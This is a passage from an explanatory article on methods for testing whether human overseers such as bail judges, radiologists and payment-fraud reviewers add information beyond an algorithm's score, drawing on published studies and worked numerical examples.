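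The method also assumes that judges are trying to predict misconduct. Bail in this city fits this assumption unusually well because the law allowed judges to consider nothing else. A payments reviewer might instead release a suspicious payment to keep an important customer happy, and the method would count that as poor prediction. Angelova and colleagues checked several alternative objectives. In every subgroup they examined by race, age, education and charge severity, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

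The extrapolation does not require all judges to be equally good at predicting. Many studies that use randomly assigned judges do, in effect, require this, because they assume that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would release, plus some others. The extrapolation only requires the average relation between release rates and misconduct to continue up to a release rate of 100%. This assumption would fail if, for example, the most lenient reviewers in a company were also the least skilled. The line would then be too steep, and the company would overestimate the risk of stopped payments.

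### Judges against models of their own decisions

A judge who beats the algorithm may just be making better use of the file. To test this, Angelova and colleagues split the judges into a better group, which handled about a fifth of the cases, and a worse group. They trained a model on each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs, so that it reproduced whatever was predictable about how those judges used the file. They then simulated releasing defendants in order of their predicted likelihood of release by those judges, starting with the highest, while keeping each judge's release rate the same, and estimated the resulting misconduct.

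This is the judgment researchers' bootstrapping with missing outcomes, and the gap between a judge and the judge's model comes from the residual.

| | Better judges | Worse judges |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct compared with the algorithm | 1.5 points lower | 3.5 points higher |
| Part attributed to predictable use of the algorithm's inputs | 0.2 points | 0.7 points |

The models of the two groups performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The groups also overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar scores, and they did not weight any input significantly differently. Nearly all the difference between the groups is therefore in the residual, which lowered misconduct for the better judges and raised it for the worse ones. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as good and bad use of private information.

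Part of the pattern arises because judges were grouped by their estimated performance against the algorithm. The two models perform much like the algorithm, so a judge who beats the algorithm will nearly always beat the model as well. Some judges in the better group were probably lucky, but luck cannot fully explain their performance, because it persisted. A judge whose first half of cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's had a rate 0.69 points above it in the second half, on average (standard error 0.27). A stricter test would sort judges on one half of their cases and compare them with their models on the other.

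Other evidence shows more directly what the judges responded to. Angelova and colleagues found that an out-of-state address does little to predict misconduct, yet the worse judges were about 9 percentage points less likely to release defendants who had one, compared with 3 points for the better judges. After a judge heard the case of an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, release rates fell by 5.6 points among the worse judges but did not fall among the better ones (p = 0.064 for the difference). Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and less on race.

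Whether any of this was private information depends on what counts as X. Angelova and colleagues define private information as everything the algorithm does not use, including items printed in the report that judges received, such as the defendant's address and a pretrial officer's concerns. A better model could have used those items. Adding such fields to the models of the judges changed the results by 0.3 points or less, so they explain little of the better judges' advantage. But judges generally decided from the report alone, before the hearing, and the hearing usually took less than fiveminutes. Much of what they knew must therefore have been on paper, perhaps in the detailed description of the charges. Judges may have learned more from reading the report than a table of coded fields could capture, which is a real contribution, but a language model might be able to match it.

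The better judges may have changed outcomes as well as predicted them. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9.3 percentage points more likely to require treatment for drug or alcohol problems. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, the defendants they released would behave better even if the judges were no better at choosing whom to release. Comparing judges at equal release rates cannot separate these explanations, because it treats all releases alike, whatever conditions the judge set.

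The recorded outcome can also depend on more than the overseer's decision. Of the defendants released against a recommendation to detain, 82% had to pay bail first, so their release depended partly on whether they had the money. A company has a similar problem if it counts a payment as "stopped" when the reviewer only delayed it and the customer then abandoned it. The company should log the reviewer's decision separately from what eventually happened to the payment.

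### Bounds on the missing outcomes

An analyst who does not trust a fitted line can calculate the most the missing outcomes could matter. For the reviewer who released 850 payments with 55 frauds and stopped 150, the fraud rate among the stopped payments could be anything from 0% to 100%, which is useless by itself. Angelova and colleagues did the same with the bail data, assuming first that every detained defendant would have committed misconduct and then that none would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

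Comparison with a lenient colleague makes the bounds much tighter. Suppose another reviewer receives 1,000 payments from the same queue at random and releases 950, of which 86 prove fraudulent. The colleague's 1,000 payments then contain between 86 frauds, if none of the 50 stopped payments were fraudulent, and 136, if all of them were. Since both reviewers receive the same mix of payments, the first reviewer's 1,000 must contain between 86 and 136 frauds too. She released 55 of them, so the 150 payments she stopped contained between 31 and 81, a fraud rate of 21% to 54%. Even 21% is far above the 6.5% rate among the payments she released. Apart from sampling error, this shows that she has private information, and the method doesn't require a line or the outcome of any stopped payment.

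Bounds can also reveal mistakes. Suppose a reviewer releases payments from new accounts, of which 30% prove fraudulent, and stops payments to foreign merchants, of which at most 20% could be fraudulent whatever the missing outcomes are. Releasing some of the payments to foreign merchants and stopping an equal number from new accounts would reduce fraud. The reviewer may have private information about individual payments in both groups, but that information can't justify the current choice unless mistakes do more harm in one group than in the other.

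The economist Ashesh Rambachan has used partial identification, a general term for reasoning with bounds, to study prediction mistakes. He estimates that at least 20% of judges making pretrial detention decisions in New York City make systematic mistakes about misconduct risk given defendants' characteristics, as Courthouse News reported in *can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This figure is compatible with the 90% in the other city because it is a minimum, and because a judge can do worse than an algorithm through inconsistency alone, without any systematic mistake. A judge who makes systematic mistakes about recorded characteristics, such as overreacting to age, may also still have useful private information that is not on file.

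### Randomising who sees the AI output

Ben-Michael and colleagues need neither the line nor many overseers, because they show the AI recommendation in a random selection of cases. For example, suppose a company shows reviewers the score for 1,000 payments, hides it for another 1,000, and learns outcomes only for the payments they release.

| | Score hidden | Score shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
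| Fraudulent payments released | 55 | 50 | −5 |
| Honest payments released | 795 | 850 | +55 |
| Honest payments stopped | unknown | unknown | −55 |

Because the company chose at random, both groups contain the same number of honest payments on average. If the reviewers released 55 more honest payments in one group, they must have stopped 55 fewer in that group. The company knows this difference even though it still doesn't know how many wrongful stops occurred in either group. If a missed fraud costs £50 and a wrongful stop costs £10, showing the score saves £250 + £550 = £800 per 1,000 payments.

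The argument requires that the score affect outcomes only through the reviewer's decision, an assumption Ben-Michael and colleagues call single-blind assignment. This assumption would fail if a judge told defendants what the algorithm had recommended and this changed their behaviour. The argument also requires that a judge's decision in one case not depend on whether the judge saw a recommendation in an earlier one.

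A study in Dane County, Wisconsin, applied the design to judges' decisions to either require cash bail or release a defendant on a signature. The recommendation came from a risk score based on the defendant's age and criminal history. Showing judges the recommendation increased their agreement with it by about 6 percentage points but did not significantly change their rate of wrong decisions.

That comparison measures what the AI output adds to a person. For the overseer's contribution, the comparison has to be with the AI system alone, which decided no cases in the trial. However, anyone can compute what it would have recommended, and only disagreements matter, because where the judge and the algorithm agree they are right or wrong together. Among 943 cases that judges decided without the recommendation, there were two kinds of disagreement:

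- In 195 cases the algorithm wanted cash bail and the judge did not. The outcomes show who was right.
- In 89 cases the judge required cash bail and the algorithm would not have. Y(0) is missing, so either could have been right.

Suppose k of the 195 defendants went on to misbehave. The algorithm was then wrong about 195 − k of them and the judge about k, so the algorithm made 195 − 2k more errors. In the other 89 cases, the algorithm could at best be right every time, which would give it 89 fewer errors than the judge. So if k is below 53, or about 27% of the 195, the algorithm makes more errors overall whatever the missing outcomes are. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate tighter bounds by also using the cases where judges saw the recommendation. They found that the algorithm alone made significantly more errors than judges did, whether or not the judges saw its recommendation, for both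 missed court dates and new violent crime. A large language model released by the time of their 2024 paper also did worse than the judges when evaluated with the same method.

The two studies make different comparisons, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the one from the mid-Atlantic city. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail in about 37% of cases, while judges without its help required it in 25%. If most defendants behave well and every error counts the same, the stricter decision-maker will make more errors even if both rank defendants equally well. Angelova and colleagues remove this difference by holding the release rate fixed. The Dane County result therefore shows that replacing the judges with the algorithm as it stood would have increased errors, but it does not show that the judges ranked defendants better or had private information. Giving wrongful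 bail a different weight, or the algorithm a more lenient cutoff, could change the result.

An organisation willing to let the AI system decide alone in a random half of cases does not need bounds. It can calculate the difference between review and no review directly, using the arithmetic for hidden and visible scores.

### Letting some stopped cases proceed

The most direct way to learn what would have happened to stopped cases is to release a few of them at random. The reviewer records her judgment first, and a random draw releases, say, one in five of the payments she would have stopped. Each released payment represents five such payments in the analysis.

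If the company releases 30 of the 150 marked payments and 9 turn out to be fraudulent, it can estimate the fraud rate among all 150 at 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 50%. This is clearly above the 6.5% among the payments she passed, so 30 releases are enough to show that her marks contain information. But the interval includes the break-even point, which is about 17% in this example, so it remains uncertain whether acting on the marks saves money. Releasing the 30 payments costs £450 in missed frauds but avoids £210 in wrongful stops, so the experiment costs £240.

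Random release also solves the problem of decisions that change outcomes. In the example where stopping cases at random cut the risk from 30% to 10%, a released sample of the cases the overseer wanted to stop would go wrong 30% of the time, the same as the rest. For the overseer who picked out the risky half, the released sample would go wrong 50% of the time, compared with 10% for the cases she passed.

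The obvious objection is that someone believed these cases should not proceed. A payments company can limit the sample to small amounts and refund every loss, bearing the cost itself. But a court cannot undo the harm to the victim of a crime committed by a defendant the judge wanted to detain, and a hospital cannot send a bleeding patient home against the physician's judgment just to test that judgment. The people who would be harmed have not agreed to take part and gain little from the result.

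Random release is easier to defend when the right decision is in doubt, for instance when two reviewers disagree about a case or the reviewer puts its risk close to the break-even point. However, the results will cover only such cases, where the overseer's judgment matters least. A sample of small payments has a similar limitation, because fraudsters who steal £40 may leave different traces from those who steal £40,000. For large payments, the company can thoroughly investigate a random sample of stopped cases without releasing the money, because whether a payment is fraudulent doesn't depend on its release.

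## Trials that control what the overseer sees

Once a reviewer has seen the AI score, her judgment combines what she knows about the payment with her reaction to the score. Many companies have only this later judgment, because the score is already on the screen when she opens the file. Call it F, to distinguish it from H, the judgment she would have made without the score. A simple model treats F as a weighted average, where w is the weight she gives the AI output:

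F = w × A + (1 − w) × H

F − A = (1 − w) × (H − A)

Subtracting the score gives the second line, which still contains A and depends on a weight the analyst doesn't know. If the score is 0.10 and the overseer's final judgment is 0.20, she may have estimated 0.20 herself and ignored the score, estimated 0.30 and given the score half the weight, or estimated 0.60 and given it 80% of the weight.

Subtracting the score from a reviewer's final judgment can also make an uninformed reviewer look informed. Suppose half the payments score 0.40 and half score 0, but the true fraud rates are 30% and 10%. The reviewer's own estimate is 20% for every payment, and she averages it with the score, so her final judgments are 0.30 and 0.10. Her adjustments to the score are exactly right on average, even though she can't tell one payment from another without the score.

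Comparing only payments with the same score prevents this mistake, because her final judgment never varies among them. But the comparison can miss information she does have. A reviewer who always copies the score has a w of 1, so F equals A and reflects nothing else she knows. If a low score leads her to skip the phone call, she never gets the information, so no formula can recover it.

The log must also contain everything the AI system displayed. If the screen listed reasons for the score and the log omitted them, the analyst may credit the reviewer with information that came from the AI system.

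### Three ways to separate knowledge from reaction

A company can change what reviewers see, and when they see it.

| Design | What it identifies | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Record H before showing A | Her own judgment of each case, and how far the score moves it | Committing to an answer may change how she uses the score |
| Hide A in a random half of cases | The average effect of the AI output on her judgments | No case has both H and F |
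| Provide extra information in a random half of cases | What that information adds to her judgments | Covers only information the company can withhold |

Recording the overseer's own estimate, H, before she sees the AI's score makes it easy to calculate w, the weight she gives that score. If she starts at 0.30, sees a score of 0.10 and finishes at 0.15, she has moved three quarters of the way to the score, so w is 0.75. Rounding and second thoughts make the figure for any one case unreliable, so the analyst should estimate w across many cases.

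Hiding the score at random can help with missing outcomes, and it also yields judgments that neither the score nor an earlier commitment has influenced. The analyst can compute the residual correlation C for the hidden and visible halves, using the same baseline. If C is much lower where reviewers saw the score, they had information that their final judgments did not reflect.

Randomly varying the extra information reviewers can get shows how much of their contribution depends on it. Suppose reviewers are allowed to phone the customer in a random half of cases, and C is 0.28 in those cases and 0.03 in the rest. The calls then account for nearly all of what the reviewers add. Logs from ordinary work can't show this, because reviewers choose whom to phone and probably phone about payments that already worry them.

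Asking for a first judgment can change the behaviour that the company wants to measure. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared radiologists who had AI assistance from the start with radiologists who first made a provisional decision. Those who decided first found the AI advice less useful, although the extra step did not lengthen the task. People may defend an answer they have already given, so a w estimated this way may be too low for normal work. A company can check for this effect by asking for first judgments in a random sample of cases and comparing the final judgments with those in the remaining cases.

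### Radiologists with and without the clinical history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers randomly varied whether they also saw predictions from CheXpert (an image model published in 2019), the patient's clinical history, or both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the model used.

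The experiment had three versions, because showing someone the same X-ray twice creates problems of its own:

- 159 radiologists read 15 patients in each of the four conditions and never saw a patient twice. This avoids memory effects, but no one judges the same patient with and without AI.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. Their judgments moved towards an AI prediction on the screen but not towards one from an earlier session, which suggests that they had forgotten it.
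- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. They certainly had not seen the prediction before their first judgment, but the effect of AI is mixed with the effect of a second look.

Clinical history moved the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the diagnostic standard, reducing the average distance from 0.22 by about 0.01. AI predictions moved their probabilities 18% closer to the AI's but did not significantly improve accuracy on average. There was no clear sign that seeing the AI predictions reduced the benefit of the history, but that benefit was so small that the experiment could easily have missed a reduction.

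The diagnostic standard is a weakness here because it came from five chest specialists who had read both the X-ray and the history. Radiologists who read the same history could therefore move closer to the specialists even where it misled both groups. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with other versions of the standard, but those also came from radiologists' opinions. The history is also private information only relative to the image model, since it was already in the hospital's records and a model that reads text could use it.

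The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but their judgments still added information. The model alone had an AUC of 0.85. A regression that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided judgments, which they made with access to the patient history, reached 0.88. Some of that gain may come from the radiologists reading the image differently, so it measures everything they added, not just the history.

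To find out why the radiologists did not achieve this gain themselves, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how they revised their probabilities:

log odds after seeing AI = b × evidence from AI + d × log odds before seeing AI

Someone who correctly combines her own judgment with the AI's evidence has b = d = 1 and counts only the part of that evidence that her judgment does not already reflect. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

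Neglecting the overlap can move a judgment in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist sees a shadow on one patient's film and estimates a 60% chance, and the AI predicts 30%. Taken alone, the AI's prediction is evidence for the condition because it is above 10%. But if the AI usually predicts about 50% for films that the radiologist puts at 60%, 30% is lower than expected, and she should lower her estimate. The table divides the cases by how the AI evidence taken alone compares with what it added.

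| AI evidence taken alone | Share of cases | Change in distance from the standard with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but too strong | 52% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

The large improvement in a quarter of the cases and the smaller losses in the rest nearly cancel out. This supports the explanation, though Agarwal and colleagues did not register the model comparison in advance. They also calculated which cases should go to the AI, a radiologist, or both. For airspace opacity, if a missed diagnosis is harmful enough, the best policy involves a radiologist in 51% of cases, mostly without showing them the AI prediction.

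### Asking only for the adjustment

A company can ask its reviewers directly for what they know. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) proposes replacing the usual request for a forecast with a request for a private information adjustment, which is how much the algorithm's forecast should change to account for information that the person has and the algorithm does not use.

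The adjustment is better than a full forecast because people are inconsistent. To make a full forecast, the reviewer has to process both the file and her private information, and she makes random errors with each. The algorithm already processes the file, so her errors with it only obscure what she has to add.

In the earlier linear example, the reviewer's full judgment was

H = 0.5X + 0.5U + n, where n has variance 1

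Suppose noise with variance 0.8 comes from weighing the file, and independent noise with variance 0.2 comes from interpreting her private information, U. If the company asks only for an adjustment, she reports 0.5U plus the noise from interpreting U. Her C rises from 0.224 to 0.373, and adding her answer to the file raises R² by 6.9 percentage points instead of 2.5, although she knows no more than before. If all the noise came from interpreting U, the two questions would work equally well.

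Ibrahim and colleagues prove the general version of this result. The advantage of asking for an adjustment grows with people's random error in using public information, shrinks with their random error in using private information, and disappears if they are perfectly consistent. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

The method works only if the reviewer knows what the algorithm uses. If she doesn't realise that the score already reflects the age of the account, she will adjust for it again. Adjusting in percentage points is also a problem, because adding ten points to a 1% risk multiplies the odds of fraud by 12, while adding ten to a 50% risk multiplies them by only 1.5. For fraud scores, it may be better to ask the reviewer how many times more or less likely her information makes fraud.

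### The same weight whether or not she knows something

The weighted average at the start of this section used a single w, but a good overseer would vary it, moving away from the AI output only when she had something to add. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) find that people tend to use naïve advice-weighting, which means they keep the weight constant.

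Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products, and a manager's own forecast is 140 for both. Her forecast for the first product is higher only because she misjudged the past sales figures. Her forecast for the second is higher because she knows about a promotion that will add 40 units. If she gives the algorithm half the weight each time, she predicts 120 for both, when she should have predicted 100 and 140. She relies too little on the algorithm for the first product and too much for the second.

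In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's at a constant weight increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which features the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even when they could not see how it used them. In a third, encouraging people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only based on their private information reduced error by 34%. This is close to asking people to adjust the algorithm's prediction, except that they still make the final prediction.

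Constant weighting matters less for detecting private information than for using it. If w never changes, F is a compressed version of H among cases with the same AI output, so both have the same C. If the manager departed from the algorithm only when she had private information, F would contain much less of her noise and could have a higher C than H. A company that records both H and F can therefore compare their C values to check whether its overseers know when they have something to add.

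### Recommendations that change the cost of a mistake

An overseer may follow the AI output without believing it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 bail cases in Kentucky, where judges decided by phone whether a defendant had to post money to leave jail. Court officers could already tell judges whether an algorithm rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law began recommending no money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk, without changing how risk was calculated.

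Lenient decisions, meaning those that did not require money, rose from 31% by about 15 percentage points in low- and moderate-risk cases, with no similar rise in high-risk cases. If the recommendation only conveyed information, it should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk level. However, the law also made judges consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of them may have learned something new. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. For cases near the line between moderate and high risk, she attributes a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions to the recommendation itself, after allowing for the judges' new information. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without an algorithm.

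Albright argues that a recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. The results fit this explanation, but judges could also have deferred to the legislature or not wanted to give the short reason that an override required. Under any of these explanations, judges' decisions can move towards a recommendation without any change in what they believe about the defendant.

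McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* by adding a personal loss for mistakes that go against the recommendation. With the earlier costs of £50 for a missed fraud and £10 for a wrongful stop, the reviewer should stop a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 10/60. Suppose she also bears a personal loss when she wrongly overrides the AI system.

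| AI recommendation | Her extra cost if she overrides it wrongly | She stops the payment above |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10/60 = 17% |
| Stop | £50 | 10/110 = 9% |
| Release | £20 | 30/80 = 38% |

Among the 1,000 payments with a score of 0.10, the 150 she thought suspicious had a fraud rate of 30%, so the company would want them stopped. But if the AI system recommends release, 30% is below her personal threshold of 38%, so she releases every payment. Her logged decisions all agree with the AI system, and no test based on them could detect what she knew. If she had also recorded a probability for each payment, her information would still be visible.

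McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation when it is least certain. This loses some information but lets the person act on their own. In a later paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), they report an online experiment in which people did better with recommendations designed to complement what they knew than with ones designed to automate the decision.

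### When people with AI do worse than AI alone

Studies of how well people and AI perform together often report discouraging findings. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and expressed the differences in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average difference |
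|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results depend on how people used that input as well as on what they knew. The last row therefore does not show that people have nothing to add to an AI system that outperforms them. In the linear example, a plain average of the file and the reviewer's judgment predicted worse than the file alone, although the best combination of the two predicted better. In a study that measured only the plain average, the reviewer would appear to make predictions worse, even though her judgment contained private information. The radiologists also had information that could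 have improved the AI predictions, but their own accuracy did not improve on average when they saw those predictions.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. They cite experiments on two tasks that used the same interface and an AI system with 73% accuracy on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with AI. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with AI, so on that task people and AI did better together than either did alone. The hotel result, which was below the AI system's own accuracy, is ambiguous. People may have known little that the system missed, or they may have overruled it in the wrong cases. Telling these explanations apart requires people's first judgments on each case.

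A later reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), suggests that many of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical study had one session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback. Compared with the better of human and AI alone, the average effect of combining them was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither was clearly different from zero. Where people also received explanations of the AI output, the averages were +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

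None of the 74 papers assigned feedback at random, so differences in tasks or participants could account for some of this, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that when researchers collect human and AI judgments independently and combine them statistically, gains over either source alone are well documented. A payments company could test feedback by telling a random half of its reviewers how the payments they reviewed turned out. If it also records reviewers' judgments before and after they see the score, it can check whether those given feedback learn to depart from the score only when they know something the score does not reflect.

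## Comparing overseers: skill, strictness and caseload

Once a payments company has shown that its reviewers add something as a team, its managers will want to know whom to promote, whom to train and who should get the hardest cases. They can't tell from the team's result, because a residual correlation of 0.28 across twenty reviewers could come from twenty reviewers who each add about the same amount, or from a few excellent ones whose colleagues add nothing. Angelova and colleagues found an uneven pattern among bail judges, only a minority of whom did better than the algorithm.

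A figure for each reviewer is easy to calculate, but the figures will differ partly because some reviewers stop payments more readily, receive harder cases, can find out more about the customer, or have better luck.

### Two reviewers on the same curve

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of fraudulent payments she marks, and her false-alarm rate is the share of honest payments she marks. On the 1,000 payments with identical recorded inputs, she marked 45 of the 100 frauds and 105 of the 900 honest payments, so her hit rate is 45% and her false-alarm rate is 12%. If she became stricter, both would rise.

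Signal detection theory separates her strictness from her skill. It assumes that each payment gives her an impression of how suspicious it is. For honest payments the impressions are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For frauds they have the same spread around a higher average, called d′ ("d-prime"). She marks every payment whose impression exceeds her threshold, and d′ follows from the two rates:

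d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal distribution. For this reviewer, d′ = −0.13 − (−1.19) = 1.07. Moving her threshold changes both rates but not d′, and the pairs of rates she could reach form the ROC curve. Two reviewers on the same curve differ in strictness, while two on different curves differ in skill if they have the same access to information.

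The table adds two colleagues who have the same d′ as she does but different thresholds, and the more skilled colleague who caught 70 frauds with 150 marks. As before, a missed fraud costs £50 and a wrongful stop costs £10.

| Reviewer | Frauds marked, of 100 | Honest payments marked, of 900 | d′ | Right verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 28 | 45 | 1.1 | 88% | £4,050 |
| The reviewer | 45 | 105 | 1.1 | 84% | £3,800 |
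| Strict | 65 | 225 | 1.1 | 74% | £4,000 |
| More skilled | 70 | 80 | 1.9 | 89% | £2,300 |

The lenient and skilled reviewers have nearly the same accuracy, although the skilled reviewer catches two and a half times as many frauds. The residual correlation C is a better guide here. It is between 0.26 and 0.28 for the three reviewers on the same curve and 0.51 for the skilled reviewer.

Real judgments show the same pattern. In *Development and validation of a high-resolution T2WI-based radiomic signature*, three radiologists each classified the same 604 lymph nodes from patients with rectal cancer. Pathologists had found 306 of the nodes malignant. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

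| Radiologist | Malignant nodes caught | Benign nodes called malignant | Right verdicts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 37% | 16% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Mid-career | 55% | 29% | 63% | 0.70 |
| Senior | 39% | 5% | 67% | 1.37 |

The junior and mid-career radiologists are on nearly the same curve, but the mid-career one calls more nodes malignant. The senior radiologist had more hits and fewer false alarms than the junior one, so the senior ranks higher whatever the shape of the curves. Ranking the senior above the mid-career radiologist depends on the model, because the senior caught 49 fewer malignant nodes but raised 70 fewer false alarms. If missing a malignant node is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm, the mid-career radiologist's verdicts did less harm than the senior's. The senior might be the better choice with a lower threshold for calling a node malignant. At a false-alarm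 rate of 29%, a d′ of 1.37 would give a hit rate of about 79%, but this estimate extrapolates a whole curve from one point. If the radiologists had recorded probabilities, an analyst could draw their curves without assuming a shape.

### Less skilled and therefore stricter

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that strictness is just a matter of taste that a manager can correct by instruction. It covers radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays at US veterans' hospitals, where patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient between the same percentiles of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%. A miss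 was detected when a patient sent home without a diagnosis soon returned and received one.

The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. They would have missed fewer if the radiologists had differed only in strictness. Chan and colleagues conclude that the radiologists also differ in skill, and that the less skilled ones choose lower thresholds because they regard a missed pneumonia as worse than a false alarm.

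A simple calculation with d′ reproduces this logic. Suppose 100 of 1,000 payments are fraudulent and a missed fraud costs 20 times as much as a wrongful stop. Two reviewers know these costs and set the best threshold for their own ability. The reviewer with a d′ of 2 stops 339 payments and misses 8 frauds, while the reviewer with a d′ of 1 stops 646 and misses 10. The second reviewer stops more payments because she can't tell fraudulent and honest ones apart well enough to release more of them safely. If her manager orders her to stop no more than her colleague does, she will miss about 32 frauds, and the extra losses will outweigh the savings from stopping fewer honest payments.

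In Chan and colleagues' model, differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions, and policies that improve skill do better than a uniform guideline. The 39% figure depends on the model's assumptions about how radiologists choose thresholds. Stronger evidence that strictness isn't merely a preference is that radiologists who diagnose more cases also tend to miss more, a finding that doesn't depend on those assumptions.

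When overseers act on cases as well as judge them, their skill at acting also has to be separated from their skill at judging. Currie and Macleod (2018) distinguish doctors' skill at diagnosis from their skill at performing procedures, and find that doctors whose decisions respond more to the patient's condition get better health outcomes. An overseer's good outcomes could likewise come from choosing the right cases to intervene in or from intervening well, and training in one will not help with the other.

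### Hiring managers who overrode a test

Companies usually can't observe why someone overrides a recommendation, but they can check whether frequent overriders get better results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017) did this in *Discretion in Hiring* at 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs. An online test rated each applicant green (high potential), yellow or red. The 445 managers could see the rating and hire whomever they preferred.

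A manager makes an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one goes unhired. The number of exceptions depends partly on who applies, so Hoffman and colleagues divide it by the largest number the manager could have made. Suppose ten green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The manager chose that yellow over seven unhired greens, which makes seven exceptions. The maximum, from hiring four yellows, would have been 4 × 10 = 40, so the exception rate is 7/40, or 17.5%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

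Hoffman and colleagues found that managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Length of stay matters to these firms because their median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. At the firms that supplied output data, managers who overrode the test more often did not hire more productive workers. If managers overrode the test only when they had information it did not capture, those who did so more often should have made better hires.

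The managers were not randomly assigned. The data also do not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all went elsewhere would seem to have made exceptions even though he had no choice. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants, and when they used only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs.

They also looked at greens whom a manager passed over for a yellow but who were hired in a later month. These greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, which could be chance. Yellows and greens passed over for a red stayed 12% and 14% longer than the reds, which is harder to explain by chance. Applicants who were eventually hired may be better than those who never were, so the comparison may be too harsh on the managers.

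The managers may still have had private information, but their mistakes or biases may have outweighed its benefit. The relation is also an average across hundreds of managers, so it may not hold for every manager who overrides often.

### Who gets which cases

A better reviewer can have a worse record just because she gets harder cases. Suppose a senior reviewer catches 80% of simple frauds and 50% of elaborate ones, while a junior reviewer catches 70% and 40%. If the senior gets 20 simple and 80 elaborate frauds, and the junior gets 80 simple and 20 elaborate, the senior would catch 56 of her 100 frauds and the junior would catch 64.

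| Reviewer | Simple frauds caught | Elaborate frauds caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 16 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 56% |
| Junior | 56 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 64% |

If the file records what makes a fraud elaborate, the analyst can compare reviewers within each type of fraud. But a supervisor who routes cases by instinct, or a reviewer who picks the easy ones from a shared list, may be relying on differences that the file doesn't contain. Adjusting for recorded inputs won't remove the effect of those unrecorded differences.

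If software assigns each payment at random to one of the reviewers on shift, their queues differ only by chance, in both recorded and unrecorded respects. This makes reviewers comparable only with others in the same draw, so it can't rank the night shift against the day shift if fraud differs between them. The analyst should check that the randomisation worked by comparing the average AI score and payment size across reviewers. If specialists must handle some cases, the company can randomise the rest, or a tenth of the rest, and compare reviewers only on the randomised cases.

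Giving several reviewers the same cases allows a stronger comparison. The three radiologists all saw the same nodes, so none had an easier set. This takes more labour, and the reviewers must not discuss the cases before they answer.

### Who can find out what

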